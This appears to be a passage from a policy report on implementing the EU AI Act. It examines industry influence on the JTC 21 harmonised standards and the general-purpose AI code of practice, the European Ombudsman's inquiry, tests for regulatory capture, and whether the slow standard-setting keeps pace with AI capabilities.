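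Developers can also influence a European standard before JTC 21 discusses it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones from ISO and IEC. The group could identify the editors of seven of those international standards. Six of these editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft. Civil society has less access at the international level, because the consumer, union and other organisations that the EU pays to take part in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees.

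#### The convenors

Each working group has a convenor, who chairs its meetings and judges when it has reached consensus. For example, the convenor can decide whether an objection from one company or consumer group is serious enough to keep the discussion open.

One of these posts, the convenorship of Working Group 2, is held by Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small and medium-sized companies. The group writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which the European Commission counts among the most important for the AI Act. The post gives SBS a check on the largest companies, but SBS also represents businesses that have to comply with the standards, so the post is weaker protection for people whom an AI system might harm.

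### Taking part without a vote

SBS is one of four organisations the EU funds to represent interests that wealthier businesses might otherwise outweigh. None of the four has a vote. The European Commission publishes their average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards, not just on AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
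| SBS | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million | Has the convenorship of Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions in several working groups |

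The grants total about €4.2 million a year and together cover all the products the EU regulates through standards. ETUC, the trade union confederation, receives the smallest grant but has one of the larger roles. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings is "a full-time job".

Groups outside this scheme also take part, including 5Rights (which campaigns for children's rights online), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit (which examines algorithms for bias). The Commission says that AI standards have attracted many more civil society experts than other safety rules have. That is probably true, since standards for lifts or toys don't usually deal with discrimination, but very few civil society experts usually took part in that earlier work.

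#### What keeps civil society out

Money is the most obvious barrier to taking part. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 when the Observatory published its findings, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when non-profits "mobilise everything they can". The EU has tried to narrow the gap with extra grants, including some for individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme.

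Experience also affects how much influence participants have. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found similar problems across all subjects. EU funding covered most of the four organisations' costs, but they still struggled with long procedures, the governance of the standards bodies and a lack of people skilled in standardisation. They also found that patchy participation in the national bodies reduced their influence at EU level, a serious weakness because those bodies have the votes.

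In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights. More money could pay for human-rights lawyers, who would add expertise, but this would do less for legitimacy because the lawyers would also be unelected.

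#### How much a voice without a vote is worth

The AI Act also provides for wider consultation through the AI Board and an advisory forum. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* argues that because this participation is non-binding, large corporations can dominate standard-setting.

Groups without a vote have some power inside JTC 21, though the institute is right that a non-binding opinion is easy to ignore. While the experts are still drafting, a convenor can't easily declare a consensus if the consumers' representative firmly opposes a clause. These groups lose most of this power once the text goes to a vote. ANEC would then need to persuade national bodies to vote against the standard, and consumer groups have very few allies on the committees with published lists.

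### The case for giving developers a large role

The European Commission defends industry's "central" role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge, and that private companies are the main users of the finished standards.

Developers' technical knowledge is a strong reason to include them in drafting test methods. A company that has run face-recognition gates at airports knows how glare, hats and ageing cameras affect the error rate. A committee without that experience might write a test that laboratories can't reproduce, which would give the Commission grounds to reject the standard. ETUC's Giorgi objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights, but also sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards.

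The argument is weaker for choices about how much harm is acceptable. Engineers can measure how much more often the gates wrongly stop dark-skinned travellers, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how large a difference is tolerable. Developers could reasonably have a large say in how to measure bias and a smaller one in setting the limit, but JTC 21 uses the same procedure for both.

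The argument from use also has merit, because companies won't adopt a voluntary standard that they find unworkable. But it applies at least as well to small companies, which are less able to afford lawyers to prove compliance some other way. They probably need the standards most, even though they have the fewest people to spare for writing them. The argument also leaves out job applicants, patients and others who never use a standard but are affected by it.

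Model providers also had privileged access to the independent drafters of the code of practice, but in JTC 21, company employees can write the texts themselves.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted rules for JTC 21 like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy. Under those rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

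The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions. She also asked to inspect internal documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and the organisations they worked for.

#### The dispute over names and minutes

By then the European Commission had changed its explanation for withholding information. In January 2025 it said that the membership list and the minutes existed, but that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing them with the public. In August it told the campaign group that it had no documents showing affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly.

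In February 2026 the European Commission disclosed that five people in the AI Office's compliance unit, and a few other officials, could log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. The Commission had earlier said that the minutes, with attendees' names, go onto that platform after each meeting. These officials could therefore read the minutes, even if the documents were stored on someone else's computers. The Commission's answer on affiliations is easier to accept, because the platform doesn't show them.

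Nobody has tested whether being able to open a document online counts as holding it under EU transparency law. The campaign group could have asked the Commission to review its August reply, the next step towards a court case, but it didn't.

The Commission had also pointed out that anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to take part, which would give them access to the documents. This helps people who want to influence a standard but not those who want to inform the public, because participants have to follow the committee's confidentiality rules. One non-profit expert described these rules as so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee".

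#### Why the Commission rejected the expert-group rules

Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission argued that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. It added that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that set their own procedures, and that someone would have to assess how publishing names or documents would affect their business.

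The point about conflicts of interest is a fair answer to part of the complaint, but the campaign group had also asked for disclosure, and a Microsoft engineer can disclose their employer without leaving the committee. Disclosure matters more when people with commercial interests write the rules, because it lets readers judge the text with those interests in mind.

CEN and CENELEC have published some information about their AI work. JTC 21 has a website and a public "dashboard" of its projects, which Hallensleben called highly unusual for a standards committee. The committee also helps to produce ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had reached its twelfth edition by December 2025 and has about 500 subscribers. These sources help outsiders follow the subjects and timetable, but they don't replace minutes or a list of participants' employers.

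#### The decision of November 2026

By April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, had received the Commission's reply and a large set of documents, some from the standards bodies. In a letter that month, she wrote that these had clarified how the Commission monitors JTC 21 and what it does to make the process inclusive. She was still concerned about transparency and asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know which legal instruments the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

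The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, meaning the Commission had not failed in its administrative duties. She said the Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation.

The finding does not show that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. Large companies could still have more influence than everyone else on the committee even if the Commission does its own job properly.

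Anjinho also made suggestions to the Commission, urging it to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) included that request in its headline but not the finding in the Commission's favour. The Ombudsman's decisions aren't binding, so the Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions.

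The Commission's request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small businesses and civil society take part. The Commission also helps to fund both bodies. It could publish these reports and make future requests or grants conditional on a breakdown of experts by type of employer and by country.

A breakdown like that would not name anyone or reveal any draft text, so neither data protection nor copyright would be a good reason to withhold it. It could also resolve most of the disagreement between the two counts, provided consultants had to say who was paying them.

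## Does the evidence show that developers have captured the process?

Developers influenced the code of practice for general-purpose AI. There is a fair case that they helped pull its treatment of discrimination away from what legislators intended, but the evidence doesn't show that they captured the code as a whole. The case is weaker for harmonised standards, because no published study appears to trace a change in any clause to a developer's request.

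### A test for capture

People often allege regulatory capture when a rule suits an industry or when companies fill most of the seats on a committee. Two Harvard professors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. They use the term only when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

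- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could dispute and show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry pushed for this on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss give an old example of evidence that falls short of proving capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president in a letter not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway regulator, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the regulator, but it contains only a prediction. Similarly, a lobbying paper from an AI developer shows what the company wanted, but not that the drafters changed the text because of it.

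The test for capture is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss say the closest case in the United States is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until its abolition, but they consider proof of the airlines' role elusive even there. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, so a lack of proof doesn't show that an industry hasn't captured its regulator.

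Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry has made a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the rule. Early theorists worried mostly about companies that wanted regulation to keep competitors out. Critics usually accuse AI developers of weakening rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture.

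In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the intent of the statutes that legislators have passed. For the code of practice, this means comparing its text with the AI Act. The test is imperfect, since companies lobbied hard over the Act too, but it is better than treating an early draft of the code as the ideal and every later change as a loss.

### The lobbying investigation

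Most of the evidence on the code comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, published on 30 April 2025. The groups interviewed people involved in the drafting, some anonymously. They also obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, and compared the companies' requests with the second and third drafts.

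According to the investigation, model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The groups' sources said that other participants never received the minutes, although the organisers had promised to share them. In the working groups, participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where others could vote for them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

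Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, who were in fact heavily outnumbered. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part through the same channels. This claim of equal access is hard to reconcile with provider-only workshops.

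Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at the outside contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had chosen one of them, the consultancy Wavestone, to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the think tank CEPS, had all three companies as paying members. Insiders said the contractors mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments. The contractors could have left inconvenient arguments out of their summaries, but nobody has shown that they did.

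Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. Campaigners still planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

The investigation has two important limits besides its authors' open opposition to Big Tech's influence. It came out ten weeks before the final text, so it couldn't cover what the chairs later restored. It also doesn't count the requests the chairs refused, so readers can't easily tell whether Google, for example, got everything it asked for or only a small fraction.

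### What changed in the code

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned readers not to treat any draft as settled. Feedback they had included might later be removed, and they might have left some passages unchanged only because they hadn't reached them yet. A change that a company won in the March 2025 draft therefore matters only if it was still in the text in July.

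| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Documented request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional | Not one of the four named risks, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when looking for others | Google and Microsoft asked for it to be optional |
| Outside evaluation of models | Compulsory, with exceptions | Compulsory, with exceptions | Compulsory, with exceptions | Google objected to compulsory outside assessments |
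| Data sets obtained from others | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | No specific measure | Google and Microsoft objected to the copyright checks |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use | None quoted in the investigation |

#### Discrimination

The second draft separated "systemic risks", which companies had to assess, from additional risks, which were optional to assess. It classed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. This could happen if many employers sorted job applications with a model that marks down applicants with foreign names. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become optional. The chairs made it optional in the third draft.

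Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups made a similar complaint in a joint letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They added that the chairs had downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.

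This change meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. The third draft moved away from that after two large developers had asked for the change.

Causation is harder to establish, because the chairs had their own reasons. They argued that other parts of the Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt better with these risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this, arguing that existing laws don't cover risks that come from the models themselves. For example, an employer's duty not to discriminate doesn't oblige the company that built the model to check it for bias.

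The Act itself also gave the chairs some support. Under the third draft, a company had to check for an optional risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Campaigners called this a loophole, but both conditions come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. A small model can mark down foreign names as easily as the most advanced one, so the chairs could reasonably have doubted that discrimination was specific to the most capable models, although the example in the preamble is evidence against that reading. The identical wording strongly suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but the chairs could have reached the same result without them.

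The final code partly reversed the change. It lists fundamental rights and society as a whole among its types of risk, though it mentions democracy only under harmful manipulation (European Partnership for Democracy, 2025). Signatories must use these types to look for systemic risks beyond the four that all of them have to assess. A developer can no longer skip these types of risk, but it can still consider discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

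Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Both statements are true on discrimination, and if this was capture, it was the weak kind.

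#### Outside evaluation

Developers were less successful on outside evaluation. In a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objected to compulsory third-party risk assessments "at every development step" and asked for a fundamental revision of the code. Google Germany's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), shows that the company sent the paper to members of parliament on 17 February 2025, about three weeks before the third draft. The entry lists five more submissions on the code to German ministries, one of them 102 pages long.

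The developers had a respectable legal argument, since the Act's preamble allows internal as well as external testing. But the final code still requires outside evaluation of some models, as Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* confirms. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could become a large one, because few organisations can test the most advanced models, but it is much less than Google asked for.

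Other groups lobbied for the opposite result. In another entry in the German register, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asks that the code require testing by qualified, independent third parties. This part of the final code matches the institute's request, but such a match isn't enough to prove capture, whether by the institute or by developers.

#### Copyright and public information

Tech companies pushed hardest on copyright, according to a non-profit representative who spoke to the investigators. Google and Microsoft complained that the proposed measures would make them prove their compliance and so reverse the burden of proof. One dispute was over due diligence on data sets. If a developer buys ten million books from a broker, for example, due diligence means finding out whether the broker had the right to sell them. The third draft only required the developer to make reasonable efforts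 to get adequate information, and the chairs dropped the measure from the final text.

The removal of checks on suppliers is the clearest lasting win for developers. It is less clear that this moved the code away from the Act, which requires developers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law but doesn't mention such checks. A developer that trains on pirated books can still be liable under copyright law. But authors, who often can't tell whether a company used their work, have lost a way of finding out.

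The final text is stricter than the third draft on infringing output. It requires companies to use appropriate safeguards to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

The chairs also kept some public disclosure in the safety chapter. Google had objected to the long list of information that companies would have to publish. In *Code of Practice*, the European Writers' Council and human-rights groups later protested that a Commission presentation suggested public transparency would be deleted. The final version requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This was another partial concession, because developers are the first to decide when publication is necessary.

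### Did developers get what they wanted?

Industry generally thought the code had improved. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) said the final version was simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still found the testing duties vague and the paperwork excessive. Google signed the code and said it had moved closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but repeated its concerns about copyright and slower approvals (Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*).

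These reactions show that changes favored the industry, but not how much of the change was harmful. Clearer rules help companies and may also help the public, because a company that spends less time working out what a form means can spend more time testing its model.

Meta's refusal to sign the code looks like good evidence against capture, since a company that controlled the text would presumably accept it, but refusal can also be a bargaining tactic. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet (2025)). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati (2025)) reports that Meta had announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before anyone had seen the final text. It argues that some people in the EU had begun to measure the code's success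 by how many large companies signed, which let companies use their signatures to extract changes.

Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works for a think tank on AI governance, also wrote that leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human-rights organisation WITNESS, likewise criticises closed-door work with industry during the drafting, but considers the final code a significant step forward. Developers probably had their best opportunity to influence the code in the unpublished last stage, yet the chairs used that stage to restore some of the text on fundamental rights. Either the companies had less influence than their access suggests, or the members of Parliament and campaigners who protested in March had more.

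Developers also wanted different things. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, criticised the third draft for reducing transparency and said this was worrying for smaller organisations (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025)). A start-up that builds on another company's model benefits from knowing how it was trained, but the model's developer may prefer to keep this secret, so a change that suits Google can hurt other AI companies.

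### Other explanations

#### Pressure from governments

The US government also opposed the code. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to taxes or fines on American technology companies. In late April the Commission confirmed receiving a letter from the US Mission to the EU criticising the code. The letter came too late to influence the third draft of 11 March, but it could have affected the final text.

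Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Big Tech used the US government as a weapon. If a company asked it to intervene and the Commission gave way, that would count as industry action under the test. Its investigation doesn't cite such a request, and the US administration had its own political reasons for opposing EU rules.

European governments have also lobbied for their own companies. France and Germany, for instance, asked for a higher compute threshold, so far without success. Elected governments are entitled to support local industry, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own. But a government can also pass on a company's arguments, which is presumably why Google and Microsoft sent their papers to national governments.

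#### A general turn to deregulation

The Commission that took office in December 2024 had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive. It soon dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for consumers to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. In February 2025 its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would create no "extra burden". The chairs could have concluded from these actions and statements alone that the Commission wanted a lighter text.

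Some changes fit this explanation better than lobbying. For example, the chairs removed every key performance indicator from the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final one. According to the European Commission, the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Removing the indicators simplified the whole code. The change on discrimination fits lobbying better, because it affected one item and two companies had asked for exactly that change.

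Campaigners reply that companies also lobbied for the turn to deregulation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the companies' positions with the Commission's proposals to loosen its digital laws, including the AI Act. This method has the same weakness as before, since many of the proposals would match the companies' positions even if the Commission had already wanted fewer rules. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* shows that several companies and trade groups were invited to respond.

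There is better evidence that companies tried to change the climate of opinion. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. SOMO also describes how these companies fund think tanks and consultancies that warn of lost growth. The organisations it contacted deny that funders decide their conclusions. Carpenter and Moss count a change in the climate of opinion as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately caused it. SOMO's evidence concerns the companies' intentions, but not how much of the change they caused.

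#### Lack of expertise

The drafters' backgrounds may also have mattered, since none of those working on systemic risk was a lawyer. A computer scientist can imagine how to test whether a model helps someone write malicious software, but deciding when bias across thousands of employers becomes "large-scale, illegal discrimination" takes knowledge of equality law in 27 countries. The chairs may have welcomed a reason to leave that decision to others.

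A shortage of expertise gives developers influence even when they don't try to mislead anyone. If only three companies have run a certain kind of test, the drafters will learn about it from those companies. The resulting rule may favour the companies, but it would meet the test for capture only if they used their position to steer it away from the public interest.

### The standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) makes the stronger accusation that Big Tech is in effect setting its own rules in the standards committee, JTC 21, and prefers ones that are "lightweight and difficult-to-enforce". Besides the membership count, it reports that Microsoft sponsored and hosted one of the committee's plenary meetings in 2024. A vice president of Futurewei, the research arm of Huawei, chairs the international committee on AI standards.

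This evidence concerns developers' opportunity to influence the process. The group does not identify a clause that a company weakened, what the clause said before or who argued against the change. No peer-reviewed study appears to do so either. JTC 21's confidentiality rules may partly explain the missing evidence, since outsiders can't compare working drafts or read the minutes.

The best source of evidence would be the comment sheets from public enquiries. Standards bodies normally record the clause each comment concerns, the change it proposes and the committee's decision. But the sheets credit comments to national bodies, so a researcher would also need to know which member of the national committee proposed the wording. With both records, the researcher could calculate how often companies' proposals succeed compared with those of consumer groups or universities.

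Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies promote international standards from ISO and IEC that often conflict with the AI Act. The Commission rejected the most prominent of these, ISO/IEC 42001, and this is the outcome that outsiders can check. The rejection shows that one safeguard worked on one standard. It is weak evidence about whether companies influence smaller choices inside a text that the Commission accepts, such as which error rate a test should measure.

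Companies could also capture the process by delaying it, since they benefit from the postponement of the high-risk duties and could slow the committee down by raising objections. There is no published evidence that any company did so, and disagreement over the scope of the standards is enough to explain much of the delay.

SOMO traces the industry's influence back further, to the expert group on AI that the Commission set up in 2018. It says 37 of the group's 56 experts represented the technology industry, and suggests that this led the Commission to regulate AI through product standards. The group may have encouraged that choice, but the EU had regulated products this way since 1985, so officials would probably have considered the same method for AI whoever sat on the group.

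### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to take the most political standards away from the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* sets out their two-track proposal.

The standards bodies would keep standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would oversee the rest, which would take the form of common specifications. These would cover products that affect many groups of people in different settings, including cases where people's interests conflict directly with the provider's or where protecting them is politically controversial. For example, the standards bodies would handle a standard for the plug on a hospital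 scanner, and the Commission would handle one on bias in recruitment software.

Yeung and Shaw argue that the current process lacks public scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies weaken protections for people affected by AI. They saw the delay to the standards as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. But the AI Act allows common specifications only when standardisation has failed, so using them for every controversial subject would probably require amending the Act.

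#### Less capture, or capture somewhere else?

Some of the advantages are real. Companies could no longer present one position through several national delegations, because the national standards bodies would have no vote. The Commission itself would have to answer for the text, and the EU's rules on access to documents and the Ombudsman's supervision would cover the drafting. Researchers would have a better chance of finding out who asked for which clause.

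But the code of practice was also drafted under the Commission's supervision, and it led to the complaints about private workshops and consultants. A case outside AI regulation is more worrying. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, the Commission copied an amendment that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had suggested into rules on data centres that it wrote itself. The amendment keeps the energy and water use of individual centres secret. This is much stronger evidence of industry influence than anything published about JTC 21, because it matches a company's wording to the text of a rule.

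The case also supports the second track, because investigators were able to find the match, which would have been much harder with a JTC 21 working draft. Moving the drafting to the Commission might not reduce lobbying, but it would make successful lobbying easier to detect. That helps only if the Commission publishes the proposals it receives and explains which ones it accepted, preferably while there is still time to change the text.

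Companies could also start lobbying over which track a standard belongs to. Accuracy tests for a scanner that reads images for signs of cancer protect patients' health, which suggests the first track. But if the scanner misses more tumours in women with darker skin, the tests also concern equal treatment, which suggests the second. A manufacturer that preferred JTC 21 would stress health and safety, while a patients' group would stress discrimination. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria and procedures for choosing a track.

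Dividing some standards would be better than assigning each one to a single track. JTC 21 could write the method for measuring how often the scanner misses a tumour in each group of patients, and the Commission could set the largest acceptable difference between groups after a public debate. Engineers would still supply the knowledge the Commission lacks, but the Commission would need enough experts of its own to notice a method designed to make the difference look small.

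## Do these mechanisms keep pace with AI capabilities?

The harmonised standards have not kept pace so far. The first took about 41 months from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal, slightly longer than Parliament and Council needed to pass the AI Act. The code of practice took about a year. The Digital Omnibus, which went through the full legislative procedure, took eight months.

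These figures are evidence against the common argument that delegated rules can change faster than statutes. The evidence is inconclusive, because a test of accuracy is much harder to write than a law that mostly postpones and simplifies duties.

### How long each instrument took

| Instrument | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | 39 months |
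| First standard, EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | 41 months |
| EN 18286, drafting and approval only | Project approval, October 2024 | Citation, October 2026 | 24 months |
| Code of practice | Call for participants, July 2024 | Adequacy assessment, August 2025 | 12 months |
| Digital Omnibus | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Publication, July 2026 | 8 months |
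| Delegated act | Notification to Parliament and Council | End of the objection period | 3 months, or 6 if extended |

The European Ombudsman dates the first request for standards to 22 May 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. JTC 21 worked on EN 18286 for only part of that time, since the project began after the Act was final.

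The figure for a delegated act is a minimum that excludes drafting time, and the actual process can take much longer. France asked for a new compute threshold in January 2025, and nearly two years later the Commission had apparently not adopted one.

### How far AI moved in the meantime

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%. CEN opened the public enquiry on EN 18286 in October 2025, the month the index appeared, and the Commission cited the finished standard less than four weeks before Anthropic published its result.

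The score rose more than sixteenfold, which looks dramatic partly because it started close to zero. Still, an agent goes from having few commercial uses to having many when its success rate rises from one project in forty to two in five.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, gives a steadier measure. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. At the earlier rate, the rise during any procedure is:

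points gained = 14 × months ÷ 12

The frontier would gain about 28 points in the 24 months EN 18286 took to go from project approval to citation, 14 in the year the code took, and 3.5 in the three-month objection period for a delegated act. The objection period is the only one of the three in which the frontier would gain less than the gap between the last two record-holders.

Both measures describe general-purpose models. A system that reads hospital scans may not improve at the same rate, so waiting two years for a test of that system may do less harm than waiting two years for a new compute threshold. But companies increasingly build high-risk systems on general-purpose models, for instance to sort job applications. The European Parliament and Council allowed for this in the Omnibus by giving the bodies that assess AI systems separate categories for generative AI and for emerging technologies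 such as AI agents.

### Why the standards were late

JTC 21's secretariat explained the delays to member states in September 2025, in slides that the Council of the EU circulated. It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. According to ETUC, Commission officials told the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for that meeting, so the committee lacked the right skills rather than members.

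The standard on risk management shows how long consensus can take. By late 2025 the working group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text. Discussing each for fifteen minutes would take more than 100 hours of meetings. The group hoped to finish its draft by mid-December, but the full draft dates from May 2026.

Standards usually record methods that engineers already use, but the blogger adamleonsmith points out that the Commission asked for AI standards in areas with no established practice. A committee writing a standard for bolts can compare the tests manufacturers already run. For bias in recruitment software, JTC 21 has to help invent the test and then get competitors, trade unions and national bodies to agree on it.

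The Commission also contributed to the delay. It requested the standards fourteen months before the Act's final text was published, so the experts began work from a proposal that was still changing. After publication, the Commission took eleven months to issue a request that matched the final text.

#### A deadline that no one could meet

The first deadline, in April 2025, passed without a standard. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reports that CEN and CENELEC said that same month that the standards would be ready only in 2026. The Commission nevertheless signed a new request on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the standards bodies up to two months to update their work programme, which would have left about a week for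 the standards themselves.

The secretariat's slides gave the new deadline as August 2026, but the decision sets it in 2025, and European Parliament Research counts that deadline as missed too. A missed deadline is one of the grounds on which the Commission can write common specifications as a fallback, so it already had that ground in February 2026, when it said it had no plans to use the power.

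The request also expires on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards aren't ready by then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it a second time.

#### Reviews, side projects and precedents

The Commission's checks can also delay standards by months. In autumn 2025 it reviewed the draft cybersecurity standard and found that it could not yet qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, and the standard was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

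JTC 21 also worked on subjects outside the ten the Commission requested. By July 2026 it had published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while the requested standards on risk management, bias and data sets were still drafts. Different experts may have written it, so dropping it might not have saved much time. But the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the programme, evidently saw the extra work as a problem. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects unconnected with the request until the public enquiries on the requested standards were complete.

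Standards for older technologies have also been late, so the novelty of AI can't be the whole explanation. Adamleonsmith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

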